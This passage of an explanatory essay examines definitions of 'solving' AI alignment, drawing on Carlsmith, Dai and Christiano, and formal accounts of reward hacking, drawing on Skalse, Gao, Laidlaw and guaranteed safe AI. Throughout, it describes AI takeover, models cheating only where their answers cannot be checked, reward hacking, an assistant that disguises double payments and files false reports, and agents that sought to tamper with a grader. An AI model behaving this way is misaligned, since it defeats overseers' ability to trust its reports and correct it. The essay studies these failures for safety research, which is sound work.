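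| Handling | yes | no | A laboratory lets its superintelligent agent do nothing but mathematics in a sealed environment, and uses weaker AI for medicine. |
| Solving | yes | yes | The superintelligent agent designs the cure itself, in the way the doctors asked, and does not go rogue. |

The 2024 notes used "handled" more broadly, for any case in which people build superintelligent agents without a takeover, including every solved case. In the 2025 essay, the categories no longer overlap. Carlsmith also asks whether people gained access to the main benefits. He calls the result "victory" if they did, and "costly non-failure" if they stayed safe but gave up those benefits. Solving the problem always brings victory, but avoiding or handling it can bring either result. The laboratory in the second row achieves victory if its weaker AI is good enough at medicine and everything else that matters.

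Solving the problem is therefore not always the best of the three options. In the notes, Carlsmith finds it plausible that large numbers of fast AI agents only somewhat smarter than humans could provide a great many of the benefits, and he thinks this would probably be notably safer. He concentrates on solving the problem because he expects that developers may build superintelligent agents soon, whether or not this is wise. Avoiding the problem also works only as long as nobody builds such agents. Still, anyone who measured progress only by how close people are to solving the problem would give no credit to a policy of avoiding it, even if that policy brought the same benefits at less risk.

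Carlsmith cares most about the benefits that would help people through the arrival of advanced AI, which he calls "transition benefits". These include help with making the next generation of AI safe, with coordination between governments and companies, and with hard ethical decisions, but not a cure for cancer.

### Stronger standards and a weaker one

Carlsmith describes five stronger standards and requires none of them. One, "safety at all scales", would mean that people could safely go on to build the most powerful AI agents possible. Carlsmith thinks humans shouldn't try to foresee every problem with such systems now. Once they have a safe superintelligence, they can ask it to work on the next generation, and if it tries its hardest and finds no safe way forward, humans would not have found one either. This argument makes motivation relevant again because, as he acknowledges, some of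 the AIs would have to choose, given their actual options, to help keep later systems safe and useful. The keepers of the superintelligent plotter would have to get honest safety research out of it, and such research is probably harder to check than a cure for a disease.

"Fully competitive safety" would mean that a careful developer could do all this without falling behind even an extremely reckless one. The alignment tax, meaning whatever a developer gives up to make its AI safe, would have to be very low. Carlsmith requires only that the tax be low enough to prevent loss of control given the competitors who actually exist. He points out that nearly everyone has reasons to avoid losing control of their AI, so reckless developers may become careful once they have better information or someone shares safety methods with them. A high enough tax would still count against a solution, because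 safety measures that slowed an AI a thousandfold would remove much of the benefit people wanted from it.

Carlsmith's definition doesn't require "permanent safety", which would mean that people never face a loss of control again. He thinks that seeking such finality is an attempt to control the future too tightly. He doesn't even require "near-term safety", which he loosely describes as no loss of control in the first few decades after the first superintelligences. If one company gains safe access to a superintelligence while a rogue AI from another company is already loose and too strong to stop, the first company has still solved the alignment problem by his definition. He wants to keep the technical task separate from what people then do with the result, and he is wary of the top-down control that stabilising the world might involve.

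A reader of Carlsmith's 2024 notes asked what would stop somebody else from building a wild superintelligence after the first developer had tamed one, and concluded that some human or AI regime would have to take over the world anyway. Carlsmith concedes in his 2025 essay that solving the problem in his sense is "very much not enough" to prevent a later loss of control. The concession is fair, but it makes "solved" a poor word for informing the public, because most people who heard that the alignment problem had been solved would assume that the danger had passed.

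The fifth standard, "complete alignment", requires AIs to fully share the values people would endorse if they could reflect without limit. The classic argument for it is that a superintelligence with long-term goals will pursue them with extreme force, that nobody will be able to contain or correct it, and that the future will be worthless unless its goals are exactly right. Carlsmith questions each of these steps. People may be able to limit the AI's options and keep the power to correct it or switch it off. The AI may have inhibitions, such as a refusal to lie, that restrain how it pursues its goals. He also doubts that human values are so fragile that a small initial error would ruin everything. These doubts don't show that a weaker standard is enough, but his definition doesn't assume that it is. If complete alignment turned out to be the only way to prevent a loss of control, meeting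 his definition would require it.

Carlsmith also mentions a much less demanding target than his own. A developer would build an AI that can do one thing requiring very advanced technology (the example involves a strawberry) with a less than 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and would then use this ability to make the world safer. Carlsmith rejects this target as too minimal because he wants to describe more fully what it would be to solve the problem.

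The two standards also treat luck differently. Suppose a developer runs a 40 percent risk of killing everyone, and everyone dies. The developer met the minimal target but failed by Carlsmith's definition. Another developer has good reason to expect a 90 percent chance of disaster but switches the system on anyway, and it happens to be safe and useful. This developer missed the minimal target but may have solved the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense, because his definition depends on whether the system has the right properties, not on whether anyone knows it does. He writes that "strictly speaking, no verification is necessary".

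### Misuse and the word "access"

One reader of the notes thought the definition was too broad. People might build a superintelligent AI that sincerely tries to help but miss out on its benefits through misuse or a failure to coordinate, and the reader thought Carlsmith would then have to call alignment unsolved. Carlsmith replied that his definition requires only access to the benefits, so someone must be able to obtain them but nobody has to use that ability well. The definition is still met if people could cure cancer with their AI and choose not to. It is also met if a totalitarian regime has the AI and uses it mainly for bad ends. Dai's measure, the share of all possible value that a system would achieve, could give such a future a very low score.

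The reply answers the objection about misuse, but it sets a low bar because Carlsmith requires only that "some humans" have access. It also doesn't fully separate alignment from the rest of the world. Whether people lose control depends partly on how well they have protected other systems, so better security for banks and power grids could bring them closer to a solution without any change in the AI. Christiano's objection that a definition by outcomes covers too much still has some force.

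The same reader wanted to separate control from alignment, and suggested that people have not solved alignment if they rely on controls much more intense than those they would find acceptable for humans today. Carlsmith answered that humans also behave well through a mixture of good motives and limited options. But he agreed that "solved" sounds odd for AIs that are like prisoners who would kill their keepers at the first decent opportunity, and he wondered whether to rename his problem. He was reluctant to add a condition about how people treat AIs, because it would raise the difficult question of what people owe them. The 2025 essay also omits the condition, but in an appendix he worries that his work might help people treat AIs in a way that later generations would look back on in horror.

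### Dai's objection about metaethics

Dai objected to Carlsmith's argument in the notes that a solution doesn't require a great philosophical achievement. Carlsmith points out that people get along without knowing what others would value after unlimited reflection. Someone rescuing Bob's grandmother from a fire can work out whether it is acceptable to kill her in the process by considering what Bob would say if asked. For harder questions, Carlsmith suggests an "honest oracle", an AI that answers questions truthfully to the best of its ability. A person could ask it whether she would regret a plan if she knew more about it, or what ten copies of her would conclude after a long debate. Carlsmith thinks that a person's "values on reflection" are roughly just the answers to all such questions, and that she must decide which answers to give authority to.

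Dai objected that everyday norms are adequate only because people seldom put each other into radically new situations, whereas advanced AI might do so all the time. He also pointed out that Carlsmith's account of values on reflection is itself a theory in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. If the theory is correct, it is the kind of philosophical achievement that Carlsmith said nobody needed. Dai is very uncertain about metaethics and doesn't want humanity to stake the future of the universe on one theory.

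Carlsmith's later work partly addresses the first objection. According to the introduction to his series of essays, he argues in the ninth that philosophy is how people extend their concepts to new cases. He also argues that AIs will have to do a great deal of it, often without human help, and must do it in ways people endorse. He expects getting AIs to do such philosophy to be harder than making them capable of it. His concern is similar to Dai's worry about new situations.

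The second objection seems right about the oracle but less damaging to the definition. If there are moral truths beyond anything a person would conclude on reflection, an honest oracle that only reports what she would conclude could leave her badly mistaken. But the definition, "no loss of control, and access to the main benefits", includes no theory of what makes moral claims true. People with different metaethical theories could agree on whether it had been met, though they might disagree about how much a solution in this sense was worth.

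### Can anyone solve alignment once?

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that does not address Carlsmith, compares alignment to marriage, parenting and relations between countries. Partners have to keep working at a marriage because they and their circumstances change. AI systems, their users and the environment will change too, so the post concludes that alignment is a condition to maintain rather than a problem to solve. It adds that there is no agreed target, since users, shareholders, majorities and developers all want different things.

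One reader replied that a system that is generally good at managing and maintaining such a condition would itself be a solution. Carlsmith comes closest to answering this when he rejects permanent safety as a requirement. He admits that it sounds strange to say that people solved a problem and later failed on it, but his definition allows this because it describes what people have achieved by a certain date, which may not last. He also needs less agreement about the target than the post assumes, because an AI goes rogue only if neither its user nor its designer intended what it does. So the objection is mostly about the word "solved", but it does have a practical consequence, which is that people have to keep checking after a successful test because they can lose what they have achieved.

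### Measuring progress before the end state

A more serious difficulty with Carlsmith's criterion as a measure of progress is that it gives the same result for February 2025, when he wrote, and for ten years earlier, whatever researchers learned in between. The world was avoiding the problem at both dates. The result can change to "solved" only after someone has built superintelligent agents, and by then people have already taken the decisive risk.

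People in the field often call this moment the "first critical try". *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) connects it to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, explains the worry with an example from the history of neural networks. For decades researchers built the networks with sigmoids, a complicated and fragile component, before they popularised a very simple one that worked much better. Yudkowsky fears that people will reach the first critical try with similarly complicated and fragile alignment methods, because they won't have had time to discover the simple ones that work.

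If that try fails, there may be nobody left to learn from it. Success would also be hard to recognise, because an AI that has not seized power may be safe, or it may lack a good opportunity or be waiting for a better one.

Carlsmith gives two reasons for hope. People can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching AIs that attempt a takeover. They also sometimes succeed at complex technical projects on the first attempt, as with the moon landing, by working beforehand in less dangerous situations similar enough to learn from. With AI, however, safe situations may not be similar enough. In later essays, he calls this the problem of generalising from "safe inputs", where an AI has no real chance of going rogue successfully, to "dangerous inputs", where it does. An AI may behave well in a test because misbehaving there would achieve nothing.

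The notes distinguish between evidence from an AI's output and evidence from the process that produced it, either of which people could use before the decisive moment. If an AI claims to have found the two factors of a large number, anyone can check the claim by multiplying them, however clever or dishonest the AI is. A new solar cell is harder to check, because a superintelligence might build one that passes every test people know and still doesn't work as intended. When the feared result is a catastrophe, people need some evidence about the process.

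Carlsmith gives a simplified example of one way people could come to trust an AI's answers when they can't check them. It involves physics problems at three levels of difficulty, and people can check the answers only at the first two. They train an AI on the first level and find that it also does well on the second, which gives them some reason to trust it on the third. The inference fails if the AI knows which answers people can check and cheats only on the others. So they also need evidence that it isn't doing this, perhaps from its written reasoning or from research on its internal workings.

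Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, comes closer to a measure of progress. He separates how hard the alignment problem is, which people cannot change, from how competently they respond to it. If $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the possible levels of difficulty, his account amounts to

$$P(\text{no failure}) = \sum_i P(h_i)\,P(\text{no failure} \mid h_i)$$

Progress means raising the second factor, the chance of avoiding failure at a given level of difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem is easy with probability 0.3, moderate with 0.4 and hard with 0.3, and that the chances of avoiding failure in these cases are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1. The total chance of avoiding failure is then about 0.52. If better methods raise the chance in the moderate case from 0.5 to 0.7, the total rises to about 0.60. It also rises to 0.60 if methods stay the same but researchers learn that the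 easy case has probability 0.4 and the hard case only 0.2. The total alone doesn't distinguish these two changes, although only the first makes people better at dealing with the problem. Learning how hard the problem is can still be valuable, because it helps people decide when to slow down.

Carlsmith divides this competence into three main abilities. "Safety progress" is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, "risk evaluation" is the ability to judge how dangerous a given step would be, and "capability restraint" is the ability to hold back when a step would be too dangerous. The aim is to keep a developer's most capable system within the range of systems it can build safely. On this view, progress can be gradual, and people can look for evidence of it now, for example in dangerous-capability tests or audit scores for current models. But nobody can directly observe where the safe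 range ends, so every estimate of the remaining margin depends on how good the risk evaluation is.

Carlsmith also lists milestones people could aim for on the way, including a global pause in AI development and AI systems that safely do alignment research. A pause is relatively easy to observe, but it is an achievement only if people use the time well. Automated alignment research might help much more, but people would first have to find out whether it is any good, and they may not know whether they can trust the AI systems that produce it.

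Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a more modest aim for early human-level AI, catching and correcting misaligned models even if nobody can solve alignment. Developers can observe success at this aim more often than success at Carlsmith's, since they can count and study each misaligned model they catch. They can't count the ones they miss, so a year without a catch could mean that the models were fine or that the tests were too weak. Developers can narrow this down by deliberately training some models to misbehave and seeing how many the tests find, although models that became misaligned by accident may be harder to find.

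## A mathematical test: when is a stand-in reward safe to optimise?

Under Carlsmith's definition, the alignment problem can count as solved only after superintelligent agents exist. Some researchers have looked for a test that developers could apply to a training objective before training starts. The objective is nearly always a proxy for the true reward, so the test has to show whether a system could score better on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward.

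### A verifier and two tolerances

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, begin with an imaginary judge that they call an "alignment verifier". It is a function $V$ that takes a whole sequence of states of the world, $\bar s$, and returns 1 if the sequence is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. An objective is then $(\epsilon,\delta)$-aligned if

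$$\Pr_{\pi}\left[V(\bar s)=1\right]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

for every policy $\pi$ whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum. The tolerance $\delta$ is the chance of a bad outcome that people will put up with. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is there because training seldom finds the exact maximum. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the test harder to pass, since it covers more policies.

The paper's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that keeps learning on the road. The reward subtracts points for accidents, for driving below the legal speed and for jerky movement. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at exactly the legal speed. They have no accidents and hardly any jerky movement, so the policy earns close to the maximum reward, but any human observer would give it a 0. The designers forgot to make the reward depend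 on whether people can use the cars.

People have only an intuitive idea of the verifier $V$ and can't write it as a program. If they could, they could easily make almost any reward aligned by subtracting an enormous penalty whenever $V$ returns 0.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then reject their own definition because it covers too much. If the cars work perfectly but professional drivers lose their jobs and social unrest follows, the verifier returns 0 and the objective counts as misaligned, although the same could happen with any labour-saving machine. Christiano made nearly the same complaint about definitions based on good outcomes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose judging the policy only inside a simulator, where a person can watch it. Harm that appears later in the real world counts as a side effect of technology or as misuse.

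This version comes with a guarantee that people can compute. If a policy fails more often than $\delta$, a person who watches at least $\ln(1/\nu)/\delta$ random runs has a probability of at most $\nu$ of seeing no failures. With $\nu = 0.05$, it takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, and about three million to rule out a rate above one in a million. The furniture maker who watched 100 runs without a breach of her approval rule can rule out a breach rate above 3 percent at the same level of confidence.

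All this assumes that a person watching a run can tell whether it is aligned, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that they may not be able to. They imagine a chatbot rewarded for making people happy, which gradually makes them less intelligent because less intelligent people are happier. Nobody watching the conversations would notice. The furniture maker's evening ratings failed in the same way, since she gave higher marks to the five false reports.

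They also prove that ordinary learning from a fixed set of data is safe in their sense, but the verifier in the proof checks only the data, not the system's outputs, so every possible output passes. The proof is therefore little help in judging a chatbot, because people worry about its outputs.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do without a verifier and compare two rewards directly. Write $J^*(\pi)$ for the true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for the proxy reward it earns. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

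$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. Suppose the house has three rooms, and the owner forgets to mention the kitchen. The proxy then gives the robot one point for cleaning the attic, one for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The table shows everything the robot can do if it doesn't choose at random, and the true reward of each option for two different households.

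| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward if every room is worth 1 | True reward if the kitchen is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If every room is worth the same, the omission does no harm by this test, because whenever the proxy rises from one row to another, the true reward rises or stays the same. If the kitchen is worth 3, a robot that switches from the kitchen to the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 1. Leaving out one room is safe here only if it is worth no more than either of the others.

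The proxy in the safe case becomes hackable if the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose each room is worth 1, and the robot always cleans the kitchen but cleans the attic on only half of all days, chosen at random. It earns an average of 0.5 a day on the proxy and 1.5 in true reward. If it instead cleans the attic every day and never cleans the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 but the true reward falls to 1.

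The main theorem is that this happens whenever the set of policies is broad enough. An unhackable proxy must then either rank all the policies in the same order as the true reward, which makes it as good as the true reward, or give them all the same score, which makes it useless. "Broad enough" means that the set contains an open set, so one can start from some policy in it, change the probabilities of actions slightly in any direction, and stay inside.

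The reason is that expected reward is linear. Count how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, and the policy's reward is a weighted sum of these counts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the count and $R(s,a)$ the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function therefore has one direction in the space of counts in which it rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward rise fastest in different directions, some small step always raises one and lowers the other. A policy that can take small steps in every direction can take that step.

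Training should weed out bad policies, but Skalse and colleagues show that considering only good ones doesn't avoid the problem. The policies whose proxy reward is within some small distance of the best still form a broad set, and so do the policies that are almost deterministic and only occasionally try something else. If the robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen every day and the attic on 90 percent of days, it earns a proxy reward of 1.9 out of a possible 2 and a true reward of 2.9. It can gain the last 0.1 on the proxy by cleaning the attic every day and no longer cleaning the kitchen, but its true reward then falls to 2.

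For a finite set of policies, the result is the opposite. If at least two policies in the set differ in their counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. There are only finitely many steps between the policies, so one can turn the proxy's direction slightly away from the true one before any step changes sign. The proof starts from the true reward and turns it until two policies it ranked differently become tied. Finding a proxy this way requires the true reward, and the proxy may differ from the true reward only by that single tie.

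### Reversals that may never happen

A hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in the set in opposite order, whether or not training would ever lead from one to the other. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some conceivable policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes would not find that policy.

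In the house with three equal rooms, a robot that already cleans everything on most days can improve its proxy score by visiting the attic more often, and it gains nothing by skipping the kitchen. If its battery lasts for only two rooms, training will make it skip the kitchen. The outcome depends on whether the omitted goal competes with the rewarded ones for time or energy, but the theorem holds in both cases. Skalse and colleagues mention earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that does depend on such competition. Under assumptions about diminishing returns and rising costs, they showed that leaving out features can drive the true reward down without limit.

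The test also doesn't measure how much people would lose. If the kitchen is worth 1.01 and the other rooms 1, the household loses only a hundredth of a point by switching from kitchen to attic, yet the proxy is hackable, just as it would be if the kitchen were worth 1,000. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting each one by the chance that training leads to it, but they don't work out either idea. The weighting would require a theory of how training moves through the space of policies.

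It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to neural networks. A network with a fixed number of adjustable values can represent only a small subset of all possible policies, and that subset need not contain an open set. For infinite sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. So the theorem does not strictly prove that every proxy for a chatbot is hackable. But relying on this gap would be strange, because nobody chooses a network's architecture to rule out the policies that would exploit errors in the reward.

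The most basic difficulty is that the definition assumes a true reward, which nobody can write down for most tasks. There may not even be a single true reward. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* treats the question of whose interests count as a separate source of misalignment, which can remain even when the objective is exactly right for somebody. For example, the two households in the table could be two people in the same house, one who cooks and one who doesn't. The robot's proxy, restricted to the eight rows, would then be unhackable for one of them and hackable for the other.

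### Measuring the damage

The hackability test doesn't show when the damage begins or how bad it gets. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its score the "gold" reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as proxies.

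They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimised policy gives every answer the same probability as the initial one and grows as the two drift apart. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

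$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how quickly the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Someone watching only the proxy would see its score keep rising throughout this decline.

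Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they checked it with $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training data generally helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise sooner.

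They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer ones higher far beyond the point where length helps. Simple random noise in the proxy would not explain a fall, because under their assumptions the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly.

But the gold reward was itself a model, trained on human preferences and with errors of its own. The experiment therefore measured the gap between the proxies and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and people, which includes errors from preference data that misrepresent what people want. The gold model and the proxies also had the same basic design, and Gao and colleagues warn that such models may make correlated errors. They add that their systems were too weak to manipulate the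 proxy on purpose and that the curves may not hold for systems that can. Such manipulation is no longer a remote possibility, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were looking for a way to trick or tamper with a grader.

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and learn directly from the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward.

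Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and looked at how much a developer gains from more preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. They also proved a ceiling for an idealised case in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

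$$\text{gain} \ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, more optimisation can't raise the limit and may instead exploit the proxy's errors. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow no faster than this logarithm.

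In the experiments, the best gold reward that each proxy could deliver grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were exactly proportional, using 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the gain by only about 40 percent. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a new policy. They say that both policy training and human preferences still need to be tested.

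### Comparing the result with a reference policy

Gao's curves suggest two possible limits for safe optimisation. One is the peak, after which further optimisation does harm. The other is the point where the curve returns to zero and the system is no better than it was before optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the second.

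They wanted a definition that does two things. It should separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones, because if someone optimises the exact opposite of the true reward and gets a terrible result, nobody would say that the system hacked a proxy. It should also say how bad a result must be, since a mediocre chatbot is different from one that writes nonsense. Both parts of their answer use a reference policy $\pi_0$, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before RLHF. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy:

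$$J^*(\pi) < J^*(\pi_0)$$

The formal definition now includes the outcome. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true goal is short journey times, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The optimised cars, however, block the slip roads onto the motorway, so traffic already on it flows freely while everyone else waits indefinitely. Average speed rises, but journeys take far longer than with human drivers.

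The cleaning robot shows how much milder this test is. If the reference policy tosses a coin for each room, all eight rows of the table are equally likely, and the proxy correlates with the true reward in both households. When every room is worth 1, the reference policy earns 1.5 on average and a robot that maximises the proxy earns at least 2, so there is no reward hacking. When the kitchen is worth 3, the reference policy earns 2.5 on average, but a robot can maximise the proxy by cleaning only the attic and bedroom, which earns 2 and counts as reward hacking. Reward hacking is possible only if the kitchen is worth more than 2. Under the test of Skalse and colleagues, that threshold was 1 for a robot that never acts at random, and if the robot can act at random, the proxy fails unless the kitchen is worth nothing.

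Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, and let $\sigma^*$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_0)}{\sigma^*} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the reference policy, and it grows steeply when the new policy often does what the reference policy rarely did. One can split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that doesn't. The inequality covers the worst case, in which the second part contributes as much to the new policy's proxy gain as the policy's distance from the reference policy allows. Any gain beyond that amount must reflect an increase in the true reward.

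For the household with the valuable kitchen, $\rho$ is about 0.43. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and bedroom on 70 percent of days instead of 50, and still cleans the kitchen on 50 percent. The inequality guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.13, and it rises by 0.4. If the robot always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality no longer guarantees an improvement, and the true reward falls by 0.5.

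This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy. RLHF usually includes such a penalty already, based on the KL divergence between the two policies' action choices. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a penalty on $\chi^2$ divergence, and for comparing the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward in their five test environments, where higher is better.

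| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot trained with RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Robot watering tomatoes in a toy world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

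Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy every time. The evidence for the new penalty is good in the insulin simulation but weak for the chatbot, where the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between training runs with the KL penalty. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, there is no practical distinction between situations and actions, so only the change from KL to $\chi^2$ could matter. That distinction should matter more for agents that take many steps. The figures also use the best strength for each penalty, which someone who can't see the true reward wouldn't know.

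Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence and worked much like stopping training early. They warned that this might depend on their settings. Their finding doesn't contradict the table, which has no column for early stopping, but it leaves open how much of the benefit comes from the form of the penalty and how much from optimising less.

The chatbot's "true" reward was again a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot directly on it to see the best possible result, because they found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimisation.

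A bad reference policy also weakens the test, because a system can exploit its proxy freely and still earn more true reward than that policy. When the furniture maker's assistant learned to disguise its double payments, her ratings rose but the number of good runs stayed the same. If good runs are the true reward, this isn't reward hacking under the new definition, because the true reward didn't fall. It counts as reward hacking only if the true reward also includes honesty.

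Other researchers have found the weaker definition useful because a method can meet it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under the assumptions of its main theorem, that a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable in this sense. Under the stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues, the corrected proxy would have to rank all policies, or at least a broad set of them, exactly as the true reward does.

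### What the definitions are good for

Großmann cites the hackability theorem and Gao's curves as evidence that training can't guarantee alignment, because it always optimises an imperfect proxy. A defender of formal definitions can accept this evidence and count it in their favour. Many people had hoped to give an AI a narrow task and leave out everything else they care about. The theorem shows, without requiring knowledge of the true reward, that over a broad set of policies no reward for the narrow task can be safe under unlimited optimisation. Developers can therefore stop looking for the perfect list of reward terms and work on limiting the optimisation or the available policies. Skalse and colleagues recommend using reward learning to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before using it.

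The positive results are useful because they state their assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person can recognise a bad run. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, and that the new policy never does anything the reference policy would never do. These assumptions can be false, but people can debate each one separately and sometimes test it. The furniture maker could estimate the correlation for her own ratings by waiting a month and comparing them with what the suppliers say. She would need the true result only for a sample of ordinary days, rather than a formula for everything she values.

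Her sample would still miss rare disasters. If the reference policy causes a catastrophe once in a million runs, a few hundred ordinary days will almost certainly contain none, and the correlation she calculates will be higher than the true one. A strong enough penalty would discourage a policy that makes the catastrophe common, because such a policy would be very far from the reference policy. But she would have set the penalty's strength using the inflated correlation, so it might be too weak. Even a proxy that passed every test would be safe only as an objective. The trained system might still not do what the objective rewards, which is why some researchers want proofs about whole systems.

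## Proof that a system meets a written specification

Before regulators certify an aircraft, the manufacturer has to give positive reasons to believe that it is safe, and it isn't enough that nobody has yet found a fault. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems do the same. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Joar Skalse, who led the work on hackable rewards. The proposal concerns what the finished system does and lets developers train it however they like.

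### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that works out how well the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The proposal needs a world model because most of what people care about happens outside the computer. Without one, a developer can still prove that a payments assistant never sends an order above €5,000, which depends only on its outputs, but not that every supplier gets paid.

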